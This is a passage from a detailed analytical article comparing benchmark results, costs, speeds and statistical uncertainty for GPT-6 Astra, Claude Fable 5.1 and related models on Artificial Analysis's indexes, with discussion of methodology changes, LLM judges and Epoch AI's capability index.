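Two other Anthropic models have lower token prices than Astra but cost more per task at max effort. Claude Opus 5 has half Astra's list price, but at max effort it cost $5.86 per task and scored 51. Astra reached the same score at high effort for $1.73 per task. Claude Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's prices. At max effort it used 118,000 output tokens and cost $5.09 per task, and it scored 38.

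### The token frontier

The token frontier is defined the same way, but with output tokens per task instead of cost. Artificial Analysis found that all five of Astra's levels were on it. At medium, for instance, Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 at low or medium and used less than half as many output tokens.

As recently as September 1, Fable 5.1 had held the upper end of the token frontier on version 4.1.1. For every model that scored higher than Sol at medium effort, there was a Fable 5.1 setting that scored at least as high and used no more tokens.

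Astra does use fewer tokens, but "a third of the tokens" overstates the difference. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and one tokenizer may cut the same sentence into more pieces than another. Anthropic notes that its models since Opus 4.7 use a tokenizer that may need up to 35% more tokens for the same text than its older one. Artificial Analysis takes its token counts from the providers, so the 27,000 were counted with OpenAI's tokenizer and the 78,000 with Anthropic's.

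The published speeds make it possible to estimate the difference between them.

### Output speed and time per task

Output speed is the average number of tokens per second that a user receives after the first token arrives. For this measure, Artificial Analysis counts every model's text with the same OpenAI tokenizer, as its *Benchmarking Methodology* explains. Prices, however, generally refer to each model's own tokens.

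In late September, Astra generated 52 tokens per second at max effort, and Fable 5.1 generated 66, which is 27% faster. But Fable 5.1 took 43% longer per task (751 seconds, compared with 525 for Astra) because it wrote many more tokens.

For Astra, the time follows directly from the other two figures:

27,000 / 52 = 519 seconds

This is close enough to 525, given the rounding. For Fable 5.1, the same division gives 78,000 / 66, or 1,182 seconds, which is far more than 751, very probably because the tokens are different. At 66 tokens per second, Fable 5.1 would produce about 50,000 tokens in 751 seconds, so its 78,000 tokens seem to correspond to about 50,000 of OpenAI's.

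The results at the other effort levels support this. At each of the five, Fable 5.1's token count is about 1.6 times the number implied by its speed and time per task. Astra's token count matches the implied number to within rounding at every level except low, where the count is too small for a useful comparison.

When both outputs are counted in the same tokens, Astra wrote a little more than half as much as Fable 5.1 at max effort, not a third. It would still use fewer tokens at comparable scores. The cost comparison needs no correction, because Anthropic charges by its own token count and customers pay for all 78,000.

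Time per task counts only the time spent generating text. It leaves out overhead and the delay before each response, so a person would wait longer than the figure indicates. For example, a program that runs for ten minutes in the sandbox would delay the result without changing the figure.

### The wait for the first answer

Someone who asks a single question may care more about how long the answer takes to appear. Artificial Analysis measures the time to the first answer token, from sending the request until the model finishes reasoning and starts to reply. At max effort, both models took several minutes to start replying.

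| Date of the figures | Astra: tokens per second | Astra: first answer token | Fable 5.1: tokens per second | Fable 5.1: first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 and 10 | 54 | – | 67 | 300 seconds |
| September 22 and 24 | 52 | 352 seconds | 66 | 312 seconds |
| October 20 | 66 | 265 seconds | 69 | 174 seconds |
| November 23 | 45 | 200 seconds | – | – |

The September dates differ by a day or two because the two models' figures come from separate pages. A dash marks a missing figure.

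Speed measurements change much more than the scores do. In October, Artificial Analysis measured almost the same speed for the two models, but by late November Astra had slowed to 45 tokens per second on OpenAI's API. Server load and changes to the hardware or software behind an API can all affect speed, so a measurement from a single day is a weak reason to choose one model over the other.

The wait for a response from Astra became shorter between September and November, even though its output became slower. Slower output should have made the wait longer, so something else must have changed. Astra may have reasoned less on the test prompts, or its requests may have spent less time in a queue. Artificial Analysis doesn't give a cause.

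The wait for the first answer token depends far more on the effort setting than on the date of measurement. In late September, Astra took 3 seconds at low, 6 at medium, 73 at high, 206 at xhigh and 352 at max. Fable 5.1's wait rose similarly, from 7 seconds at low to 312 at max. The Astra setting that tied with Fable 5.1 is too slow for conversation.

The 352-second wait cannot be added to the 525 seconds per task, because most of the wait is reasoning and the time per task already includes generating reasoning tokens. The two measurements also use different prompts. The wait is more useful for a single question, and the time per task is more useful for a long job that runs in the background. Astra was the faster model for such jobs in September, despite its lower output speed.

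## Coding agents: Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code

Astra and Fable 5.1 also tied on the Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis's other main ranking, with 62 each in the September 9 article. Six days earlier, Fable 5.1 had led 70 to 67.

The Coding Agent Index scores a model together with the product it runs in, whereas each Intelligence Index evaluation runs every model in the same harness. Astra ran in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Each product has its own instructions, tools and way of managing long conversations, so a company can raise its score by improving the product without changing the model.

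The index is the simple average of three tests:

Coding Agent Index = (DeepSWE + Terminal-Bench + SWE-Atlas-QnA) / 3

Terminal-Bench therefore has a weight of 33%, compared with 10% in the Intelligence Index.

### What the three tests measure

DeepSWE has 113 tasks in which an agent changes an existing software project. One task is to add sorting by several criteria to fd, a program for finding files. *DeepSWE*, the developers' introduction to the test, reports that they wrote the tasks from scratch, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. The prompts are about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code.

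Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, the German methodology page for the September version, explains how these tasks are run. The company blocks the agent's internet access, except for the connection to the model. When the agent finishes, a program tests its changes in a separate environment, and the attempt either passes or fails.

SWE-Atlas-QnA comes from Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data. The test has 124 questions about how a piece of software works. The agent has to follow the code through several files and explain what it does. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion in a rubric and the agent hasn't changed any of the project's tracked files.

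Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, judged these answers, and its verdicts may not have been very consistent. In October, Artificial Analysis switched to an OpenAI judge with five votes per criterion and reworded 127 of the 1,306 criteria, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

The third test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, uses the same 66 command-line tasks as in the Intelligence Index. The tasks and solutions are public and the agents have internet access, so an agent could look up an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code therefore reads the full record of every successful attempt. An attempt scores zero if the tested agent copied the solution or tampered with the tests. Agents may install software and read documentation.

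Artificial Analysis runs every task in all three tests three times, for a total of 909 attempts per agent.

### From 67 and 70 to 62 and 62

The release-day scores very probably come from version 1.4 of the Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis wrote on September 7, when it announced the new Intelligence Index, that the Coding Agent Index would get Terminal-Bench 4.0 "soon". The September 9 article already uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, so version 1.5 must have been released between those dates.

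Version 1.5 changed all three parts. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced version 2.1, DeepSWE got updated environments and the separate one for grading, and the grading of SWE-Atlas-QnA now followed Scale AI's published method. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* has Sol's results on version 1.4, which makes it possible to see what each change did to one model:

| Test | Sol on version 1.4 | Sol on version 1.5 | Effect on the index |
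|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (2.1, then 4.0) | 83% | 37% | −15.3 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 43% | 54% | +3.7 |
| DeepSWE (1.0, then 1.1) | 69% | 72% | +1.0 |
| **Coding Agent Index** | **65** | **55** | **−10** |

The harder Terminal-Bench lowered Sol's score by about 15 points, and the other two tests offset almost 5 of those points. Sol's gain on SWE-Atlas-QnA probably comes more from the new grading than from better answers.

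Fable 5.1 lost 8 points between the two versions, and Astra lost 5. Muse Spark 1.3 did much worse, scoring 54 on version 1.5. It had been roughly level with Astra on September 3, according to the summary that OODA Loop reproduced.

Terminal-Bench could explain the whole change between Astra and Fable 5.1. In the Intelligence Index's Terminal-Bench results, Astra was at least 1.5 percentage points behind Fable 5.1 on the old edition and 7.1 points ahead on the new one. Terminal-Bench makes up a third of the coding agent index, so that shift of at least 8.6 points is worth at least 2.9 index points, and the gap to close was 3. This is only a rough check, because the Intelligence Index results come from other harnesses and the other two tests in the coding agent index also changed.

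### The parts behind the tie

Artificial Analysis (2026) published the parts for Astra and Sol:

| Test | Astra | Sol | Effect on Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 56% | 37% | +6.3 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 62% | 54% | +2.7 |
| DeepSWE | 68% | 72% | −1.3 |
| **Average of the rounded parts** | **62.0** | **54.3** | **+7.7** |
| **Published score** | **62** | **55** | **+7** |

The parts average exactly 62 for Astra and 54.3 for Sol. Each part could be up to half a point higher before rounding, so Sol's exact score could be as high as 54.8, which is consistent with the published 55.

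OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date. DeepSWE is probably the part of the coding tests that most resembles everyday programming, and Astra scored 4 points lower on it than the model it replaced. The difference is about 14 of 339 attempts, which could be luck. Still, the DeepSWE results show no sign of progress, and most of Astra's lead over Sol comes from Terminal-Bench.

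The article gives only Fable 5.1's total score, not its scores on the three individual tests. If Fable 5.1 scored 52% on Terminal-Bench in Claude Code, as it did in the Intelligence Index, it must have averaged about 67% on the other two tests, compared with Astra's 65%. In that case Fable 5.1 would be slightly better at changing and explaining existing code, and Astra better at command-line work.

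Fable 5.1's total may also include work by its fallback models, since Terminal-Bench has security tasks. Artificial Analysis scores an attempt finished by a fallback model like any other, but gives a blocked attempt zero. In Vals AI's tests, counting every fallback as a failure lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 6 percentage points. The same drop on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would lower its Coding Agent Index score by 2 points and break the tie.

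Another comparison from September put Fable 5.1 ahead in programming, as Epoch AI's software engineering tests did. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on private code licensed from companies. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first, solving 38.8%, and Astra came second. The test has only ten tasks, so a different selection could easily change the order.

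### Why Astra scored 56% in one index and 59% in the other

Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 using mini-swe-agent in the Intelligence Index and 56% using Codex here, a difference of six or seven out of 198 attempts.

Chance alone could produce a gap of this size, but Sol also scored about three points lower in Codex (37% instead of 39.9%). Two models are a small sample, but the results suggest that Codex gave OpenAI's models no advantage on this test and may have lowered their scores slightly.

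One possible reason is how each harness handles long tasks. The simple harness keeps the full history in the model's context. Codex seems to work differently, since OpenAI introduced Astra along with a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context. If an earlier error message is no longer in context, the model may repeat the mistake. The check for copied solutions could also have lowered the Codex scores, if Artificial Analysis applied it only in the Coding Agent Index.

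Older results show gaps of similar size. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists two scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for each of three Claude models, one reported by OpenAI and one from Anthropic's runs in mini-swe-agent:

| Model | Reported by OpenAI | Anthropic's runs in mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 82.7% |

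Anthropic's runs gave the higher score each time, by 0.9 to 3.8 points. In Claude Code, Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 at 87%, higher than either figure in the table. Sol, by contrast, scored lower in Codex (83%) than in OpenAI's report (88.8%). Claude Code may suit Anthropic's models better than Codex suits OpenAI's. But the testers also differed, and some of the settings probably did too, so the harness may account for only part of these gaps.

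To isolate the effect of the harness, a tester has to run the same model in different products. Artificial Analysis' Chinese-language page *编程智能体基准测试* describes how the company did this with an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. The September tie comes from running each model only in its own company's product, so a programmer can use it to help choose between the two packages, but not to tell which model would do better in a third product.

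### Cost and tokens

Astra cost $7.09 per task at max effort, about 40% less than Fable 5.1 and 30% less than Opus 5. Those percentages imply costs of about $11.80 for Fable 5.1 and $10.10 for Opus 5. Sol was slightly cheaper than Astra, at about $6.20.

These costs also depend on the version. On release day, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra matched the older Fable 5 at less than half the cost. Fable 5 cost $11.69 per task on version 1.4, so Astra must have cost less than $5.85 per task on that version. Astra's average task cost at least a fifth more on version 1.5.

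Astra's cost advantage over Fable 5.1 is smaller in the coding agent tests than in the Intelligence Index, where it cost 57% less. This may be because Anthropic charges less for cache reads, and coding agents reread a lot of text.

Astra used a third as many tokens per task as Sol. This index counts every token the model reads and writes, so its totals are far larger than the output token counts in the Intelligence Index. On version 1.4, Sol used 13.2 million tokens per task over about 112 turns, or nearly 118,000 per turn, and most of those tokens were text it had already read.

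With prices 2.5 times as high and a third of the tokens, Astra should have cost

2.5 × 1/3 = 0.83

times as much as Sol, or 17% less. In fact it cost about 15% more. Astra must have saved mostly on the cheapest tokens, very probably cache reads, and much less on the expensive ones. An agent that finishes in fewer turns would show this pattern, because it rereads the conversation less often but still has to write the code.

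The average cost also weights the tests differently from the score. In version 1.5, Artificial Analysis pooled the costs of all attempts, so the two larger tests made up 78% of the average and Terminal-Bench 22%. An agent that is expensive on Terminal-Bench therefore has a lower average cost than it would if each test counted for a third.

Maximum effort was often poor value on version 1.4. Sol scored 65 at max for $6.42 per task and 62 at medium for $2.81. Opus 5 scored 67 at max for $8.94 and 66 at high for $3.92, and its best score was 68 at xhigh. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, tested later in September, scored 3 points higher at xhigh than at max. Astra's score of 62 was also at max, and a programmer may well get similar work from a lower setting for much less.

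These costs assume that the customer pays per token. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* notes that many people use coding products through a subscription instead. For them, the plan's price and usage limits matter more than the $7.09.

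## How much the tie can show

Artificial Analysis's tests can't separate Astra and Fable 5.1 with any confidence. Their published scores were equal, and chance alone could probably change the gap between them by about one index point. The tie also depends on which tests were in the index on September 7, and on the grades other language models gave for 65% of the index's weight.

### Rounding

A displayed score of 53 can be anything from 52.5 to just under 53.5, so two models that both show 53 can be almost a point apart. Astra and Sol both showed 61 on version 4.1.1, but OpenAI's launch post lists Astra at 61.2 and Sol at 60.9.

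Artificial Analysis announced the version 4.3 scores only as whole numbers. Its side-by-side comparison of the two models on version 4.3.2 also uses whole numbers, but the column order gives a small hint about which model scored higher. The ten settings run from the highest score to the lowest, and both of Fable 5.1's 53s (at max and xhigh) come before Astra's. Fable 5.1 also comes first where both models have 51. If Artificial Analysis sorted the columns by exact score, Fable 5.1 was slightly ahead in both ties, which would fit its place on the cost frontier. But sorting equal scores alphabetically would give the same order, since Claude comes before GPT.

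Readers can't work out the decimals from the individual tests, because several of the two models' scores are missing. Even a complete set might not give the exact total, because Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating for the official total while the published rating can still change, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. He therefore copies the official total into his own gallery of index results instead of averaging the parts.

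### Sampling error

A model may fail a task today that it would solve tomorrow, and another selection of tasks might suit it better or worse. The standard error measures how far this kind of luck typically moves a score. For a pass rate p over n independent attempts, it is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Astra passed 59.1% of its 198 attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If those attempts were independent, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points. But they are three runs of the same 66 tasks. If Astra either always or never solved a given task, the second and third runs would add no information, and the standard error would be 6.1 points, the same as for 66 attempts. The actual standard error is somewhere in between. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10% of the index, so this error amounts to 0.35 to 0.61 points on the index.

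If Artificial Analysis repeated the test with the same tasks, the standard error would be at most 3.5 points. The larger standard errors estimate how much the score would vary with a different set of 66 similar tasks, which is closer to what a customer wants to know.

AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks, and each model attempts them once. It gives partial credit, so the formula for the standard error is slightly different. Astra got full credit on 41.6% of the tasks and averaged 46% on the rest. The standard error would be 1.0 points if it got exactly 46% on each remaining task, and 1.8 if it got either nothing or almost everything on each. At a weight of 5%, that adds only 0.05 to 0.09 points of uncertainty to the index, and Terminal-Bench adds at least four times as much.

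The gap between two models has a larger error than either score:

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two errors. With r = 0, the error in the gap on Terminal-Bench is 5.0 to 8.6 percentage points, or 0.50 to 0.86 index points. The error in the gap on AutomationBench-AA is at most 0.13 index points if Fable 5.1's error is similar to Astra's. Because the squares of independent errors add, the total for both tests is about 0.5 to 0.9 index points. A task that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, which makes r positive and the error smaller. With r = 0.5, the 8.6 percentage points would shrink to 6.1.

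These two tests make up only 15% of the index. The table extends the estimate to every evaluation except the two with Elo ratings. Where Astra's score is missing, the estimate uses Fable 5.1's score or an assumed value. The assumed value is 50% for CritPt and AA-LCR, which gives the largest possible error, and 60% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which is near the upper limit for Astra.

| Evaluation | Weight | Score used | Standard error (percentage points) | Effect on the index |
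|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 59.1% | 3.5–6.1 | 0.35–0.61 |
| CritPt | 10% | 50% (assumed) | 2.7–6.0 | 0.27–0.60 |
| SciCode | 10% | 62.0% (Fable 5.1) | 2.9–5.4 | 0.29–0.54 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 31% | 2.1–4.6 | 0.21–0.46 |
| AA-LCR | 5% | 50% (assumed) | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 59.1% (Fable 5.1) | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| AA-Omniscience, both parts | 15% | 60% accuracy (assumed), 51% hallucination rate | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.08 |
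| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 68.5% | 1.0–1.8 | 0.05–0.09 |
| **Combined** | **75%** | | | **0.64–1.15** |

The combined error in the gap between two models is 0.9 to 1.6 index points. Accounting for tasks that both models find hard would lower the upper end, and including the two missing Elo tests would raise both ends slightly. About one point seems a reasonable estimate, though the error could be about 1.5 points.

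With an error of that size, either of two tied models could be up to two points better on similar tasks. Astra's two-point lead over Claude Opus 5 (53 to 51) suggests that Astra is better but doesn't prove it. If two models were equal, luck would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time with a standard error of 1.0, and about 20% of the time with 1.6. The scores are also rounded, so the actual gap between 53 and 51 could be anywhere from one to three points. Astra's six-point lead over Sol is large enough to be reliable under any of these assumptions.

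The upper ends of the ranges may be closer to the truth for some tests. In a revised version of CritPt released later in the year, seven frontier models solved 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts, according to Artificial Analysis. Repeating problems like these adds very little information. The models had code tools in that version, so September's results may have been less consistent.

In the version 4.3.2 scores for professional fields, Fable 5.1 got 61 in law at xhigh effort and 60 at max. That one-point drop is probably noise too, though it's possible that more reasoning made its legal work slightly worse.

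### Margins of error and differences between testers

Artificial Analysis published the tie without a margin of error. It does calculate confidence intervals for its Elo ratings. In December, the margin for the leading models on AA-Briefcase was about 8 points, which would be worth only 0.06 index points. But that margin very probably leaves out some of the random variation in scores. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, the intervals for another Elo test, Code2Video-AA, reflect only which comparisons the judges happened to make, not variation across tasks or repeated runs. On AA-Briefcase, each model also does each task only once.

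Standard errors don't cover differences in how testers set up a test, which can shift scores by more than the standard errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, Vals AI's score for Fable 5.1 was about six percentage points below Artificial Analysis's, and the two companies disagreed about whether Fable 5.1 or Astra was ahead. Different time limits may explain part of this.

OpenAI's launch tables also differ from Artificial Analysis's results on two tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reported 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, a lead of 2.1 percentage points instead of the 7.1 that Artificial Analysis measured. With OpenAI's figures, Astra's advantage from this test would be half an index point smaller, and Fable 5.1 might have stayed ahead on the index. On DeepSWE, the programming test in the Coding Agent Index, OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for Sol, while Artificial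 Analysis measured 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol.

OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort level, which tends to favor lucky runs. If a model has the same ability at several settings and its scores differ only by chance, the highest score will be too high on average. Artificial Analysis avoids this by comparing models at named settings.

Two of the tests may have had problems. In mid-October, Artificial Analysis marked SciCode and CritPt, which together made up 20% of the index, as "under review" on its page for Astra, without giving a reason.

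The second tie, at 62 on the Coding Agent Index, doesn't add much certainty. The index's three tests have 66, 113 and 124 tasks, and by the same method each model's score has a standard error of 1.7 to 2.9 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is part of both indexes, so if its tasks happened to suit Astra, they would have raised its score in both.

### The dispute over the revisions

Artificial Analysis used three versions of the index between September 3 and September 7. Daily News' *Questions Raised Over Frequent Methodology Changes to Artificial Analysis LLM Benchmarks*, an anonymous summary of a complaint on Reddit, objects that the company changed its method twice in a week and gave more weight to private tests, which outsiders can't check. It also calls such changes "unannounced", which is wrong here because Artificial Analysis published an article about each one.

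The objection is correct about trends. Astra's drop from 61 to 53 doesn't show that it got worse, and a gap that went from five points to zero doesn't show that it caught up, because changes in a model's score across versions of the index mostly reflect changes to the index. Comparisons within one version are fair, since Artificial Analysis recalculates other models' scores too when it changes the index.

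A more serious objection is that the new tests helped Astra. OpenAI put five results at the top of its launch post: Terminal-Bench Science, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. The two tests added in version 4.3, four days later, were both on that list. They narrowed Astra's gap to Fable 5.1 by about one point, enough to turn second place into a tie.

Artificial Analysis replied in the announcement of version 4.3 that it was bringing forward changes it had planned for version 5, and that each change "stands on its own merits". When it announced version 4.2 on September 4, it had already promised more incremental releases soon and a further increase in the private share. Neither article includes an earlier plan that names the two tests, so readers have to take the company's word that it chose them before it saw Astra's results.

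The merits of the changes are easier to check. Terminal-Bench 4.0 was the newest edition of a test already in the index, and top scores on the old edition were near the maximum. AutomationBench-AA replaced one narrow kind of office work with six, has almost seven times as many tasks as τ³-Banking, and raised the private share to 45%. Private tests are harder for outsiders to audit, as the Reddit complaint says, but OpenAI's own figures allow a partial check. OpenAI listed AutomationBench scores of 41.4% for Astra, 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 26.9% for Opus 5. Artificial Analysis's stricter measure gave 41.6%, 32.1% and 28.3% on the private tasks. The close match makes it unlikely that the private set was unusually easy for Astra.

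Scores also fell for every leading model between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. Astra lost 8 points, Opus 5 and Fable 5 lost 12 each, Fable 5.1 lost 13, and Sol and Muse Spark 1.3 lost 14 each. This shows that the index got harder, but it doesn't answer the objection about the order of the models, because Astra lost much less than the others.

The same numbers also provide some evidence against favoritism. Sol, another OpenAI model, lost as much as any of the models, so the changes did not help OpenAI's models in general. Fable 5.1 leads on AA-Briefcase, the most heavily weighted of the four new tests. Someone who wanted to lift Astra above Fable 5.1 could also have picked more favorable tests from OpenAI's table. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 12.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench Science and 9.8 on FrontierMath, compared with 2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It led by 10.0 points on AutomationBench, but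 that test received a weight of only 5%.

None of this proves the motive. Artificial Analysis very probably had its own results for both models before it published version 4.3, so it could have known that the new tests would produce a tie. But the timing has an ordinary explanation. Test developers and AI companies both look for new tests when the old ones become too easy, and in September 2026 they would have found many of the same ones. Neither the complaint nor either of the two announcements indicates that OpenAI influenced the choice of tests.

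Waiting a few weeks, as the company had done during earlier launches, would have avoided most of the suspicion.

The weights matter as well as the tests, and no set of weights is the only correct one. Suppose Fable 5.1 led Humanity's Last Exam by 7.8 points, as it did with tools in OpenAI's table. Moving 5% of the weight there from Terminal-Bench 4.0 would change the gap by

0.05 × (7.1 + 7.8) = 0.75 points

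in Fable 5.1's favor. A change that small would probably have broken the tie, and few readers would have found the new weights any less reasonable.

### Language models as judges

Language models graded 65% of the index in version 4.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna alone graded four evaluations that make up 40%: AA-Omniscience, GDP.pdf, Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR. Panels with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, which make up 25%. Programs checked the other 35%.

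A judge may favor work from its own developer's models, for example because it resembles what the judge would write. Artificial Analysis hides the models' names on GDPval-AA. It also splits the comparisons evenly among the judges, so no developer's model decides more than about a third of them. On AA-Briefcase, the same judge also grades every model on a given rubric check, so a strict judge is equally strict with all of them.

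The panels limit the effect of one judge's bias quite well. Suppose Astra and another model are equally good, but the OpenAI judge prefers Astra's work 60% of the time. If the other two judges are neutral, Astra wins 53.3% of all comparisons, worth about 23 Elo points. That would add 0.12 index points through GDPval-AA and at most 0.17 through AA-Briefcase. An Anthropic judge with an equally strong bias against Astra would cancel this out.

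No other grader would offset a bias in Luna's grading. If Luna inflated Astra's score on each of the four evaluations by one percentage point, Astra would gain about 0.4 index points, more than it would from the much larger bias in the panel. The main protections are the answer keys and criteria, which leave less room for taste, and Luna's agreement with human judgment, which Artificial Analysis checked on Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR. There is no evidence that Luna favors Astra, but a second grader from another company would make the grading more convincing.

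Hiding the models' names may not be enough to keep the panels impartial either, because Astra and Fable 5.1 write very differently. Based on the ratings in AA-PersonalityBench, a separate Artificial Analysis test of writing style, a judge would be expected to find Fable 5.1's answer more eloquent 98% of the time and more natural-sounding 92% of the time. A judge could probably learn to recognize Fable 5.1's style, or simply like it. Given this difference, an equal score is also a poor guide to what the models are like to use.

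All three judges may also share some biases, which a panel can't correct for. If they all score long, polished reports higher than short ones, the more verbose model will do better with every judge.

Artificial Analysis changed the judging twice more in September. Version 4.3.1 brought in Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash for the paired comparisons. Opus 5 is also one of Fable 5.1's fallback models, so it may sometimes judge work that it partly wrote. Version 4.3.2 introduced a statistical method called Crowd-BT, which takes the reliability of each judge into account. In its standard form,

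chance that the judge prefers A = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that A should win according to the two ratings, and q is the judge's reliability. A judge with q = 1 follows the ratings exactly, and one with q = 0.5 might as well toss a coin, so its verdicts hardly count. This helps against careless judges. It does nothing about a preference that all of them share, because the ratings themselves come from their verdicts.

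Both models still scored 53 after these changes, but that may be partly because the Elo ratings in the index are frozen. The unchanged scores are therefore not good evidence that the tie was independent of particular judges.

Artificial Analysis uses a stricter procedure for its test on medical records, where three judges grade each answer and the majority decides. On AA-Briefcase, one judge decides each comparison, which is cheaper and lets the company run more of them.

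### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI scored Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its analysis, dated September 16 in *Data Insights*, came a week after Artificial Analysis's article about the tie.

This index has no fixed weights. Epoch AI collects scores from many benchmarks and uses a statistical model to estimate how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is, all at the same time. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

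expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is the steepness of its curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a steepness of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, a model two points more capable would score 55%. On an easy benchmark where the first model scores 97%, the second would score only 97.5%. Tests that nearly every model passes are therefore of little use for judging which model is better, and the calculation accounts for this automatically.

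Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130, GPT-5 at 150, and no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Some results come from the models' developers, who may publish only their better ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. New data can slightly shift a model's score even if nobody has tested that model again.

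A two-point lead is small but not trivial. According to Epoch AI, the record rose from 155.07 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.48 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At that pace, two points are about seven weeks of progress. But the uncertainty is larger than the lead. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored 161.71, with an interval from 158.95 to 164.88, or about three points on either side. If the intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 are similarly wide, they mostly overlap, and Epoch AI's result is compatible with a tie.

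The scores Lee reported for separate fields are more informative. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, meaning that its results there were those expected of a model with a general score of 170. In software engineering, it scored three points below Fable 5.1. Version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index still had no separate mathematics test, so Astra's strongest subject counted little toward its score.

Epoch AI also leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. It therefore very probably excludes AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, where Fable 5.1 seems to have been ahead. These two facts could explain why Astra comes first in one index but only ties in the other.

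### Vals AI and Arena

Vals AI's results are closer to a draw. Astra leads by about two percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but a lead that small could easily be luck on a test with 89 tasks.

Unlike all of these, Arena has people do the judging. Visitors to its site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on October 13, more than a month after the tie, Astra and Fable 5.1 joined its ranking for answers based on web searches. Arena entered Astra at max effort but Fable 5.1 at high. A result from that ranking would therefore compare Astra's strongest setting with a Fable 5.1 setting that scored two points below that model's best on the Intelligence Index.

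## September 22 to December: newer models and version 5

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place for 15 days after the release of version 4.3. On September 22 a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, took first place, according to Artificial Analysis. It scored 58 on version 4.3.2, five points more than the two tied models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed on September 28 with 56, which left Astra and Fable 5.1 in joint third place at best.

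Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists Opus 5.5 at $5.98 per task at max effort, 22% less than Fable 5.1 and 83% more than Astra. Fable 5.1 at max was therefore no longer on the cost frontier.

Opus 5.5's list price is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than Opus 5's. Anthropic also claimed that typical workloads would cost about 40% less overall because the model needs fewer tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). At max effort, however, Opus 5 cost $5.86 per task in the index, slightly less than Opus 5.5. Since every token got at least 20% cheaper, Opus 5.5 must have used at least 25% more tokens, weighted by price. Anthropic's claim may still be true at lower effort settings, which most people probably use.

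### GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra's cost advantage

Astra lost more of its cost advantage to another OpenAI model. On September 29, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point below Astra and cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra, both at max effort. It replaced GPT-6 Sol, which was a week old and had cost $1.05 per task.

The lower cost comes from the price list. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's prices, and its cache reads cost a tenth as much as Astra's. At a fifth of the price, Astra's tokens would have cost

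$3.26 / 5 = $0.65 per task

or a little less, given the cheaper cache reads. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore used at least 10% more tokens by value than Astra. Astra was still the more economical model with tokens, but its tokens were five times as expensive.

All of GPT-6.1 Sol's effort levels were on the cost frontier. At max effort, it scored about 52 points, more than Astra at low, medium or high effort, and cost less. Astra at xhigh had the same rounded score for about three times the cost. Only Astra at max had a higher rounded score, but the extra point cost $2.54 per task, and a one-point difference could easily be luck.

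Astra remained much cheaper than Fable 5.1, but few customers would have had reason to consider only those two. GPT-6.1 Sol was also competitive in programming. On the Coding Agent Index, it scored one point higher than Astra at xhigh effort, for less than 15% of the cost, but two points lower at max.

Artificial Analysis listed how much GPT-6.1 Sol improved on GPT-6 Sol in seven parts of the index:

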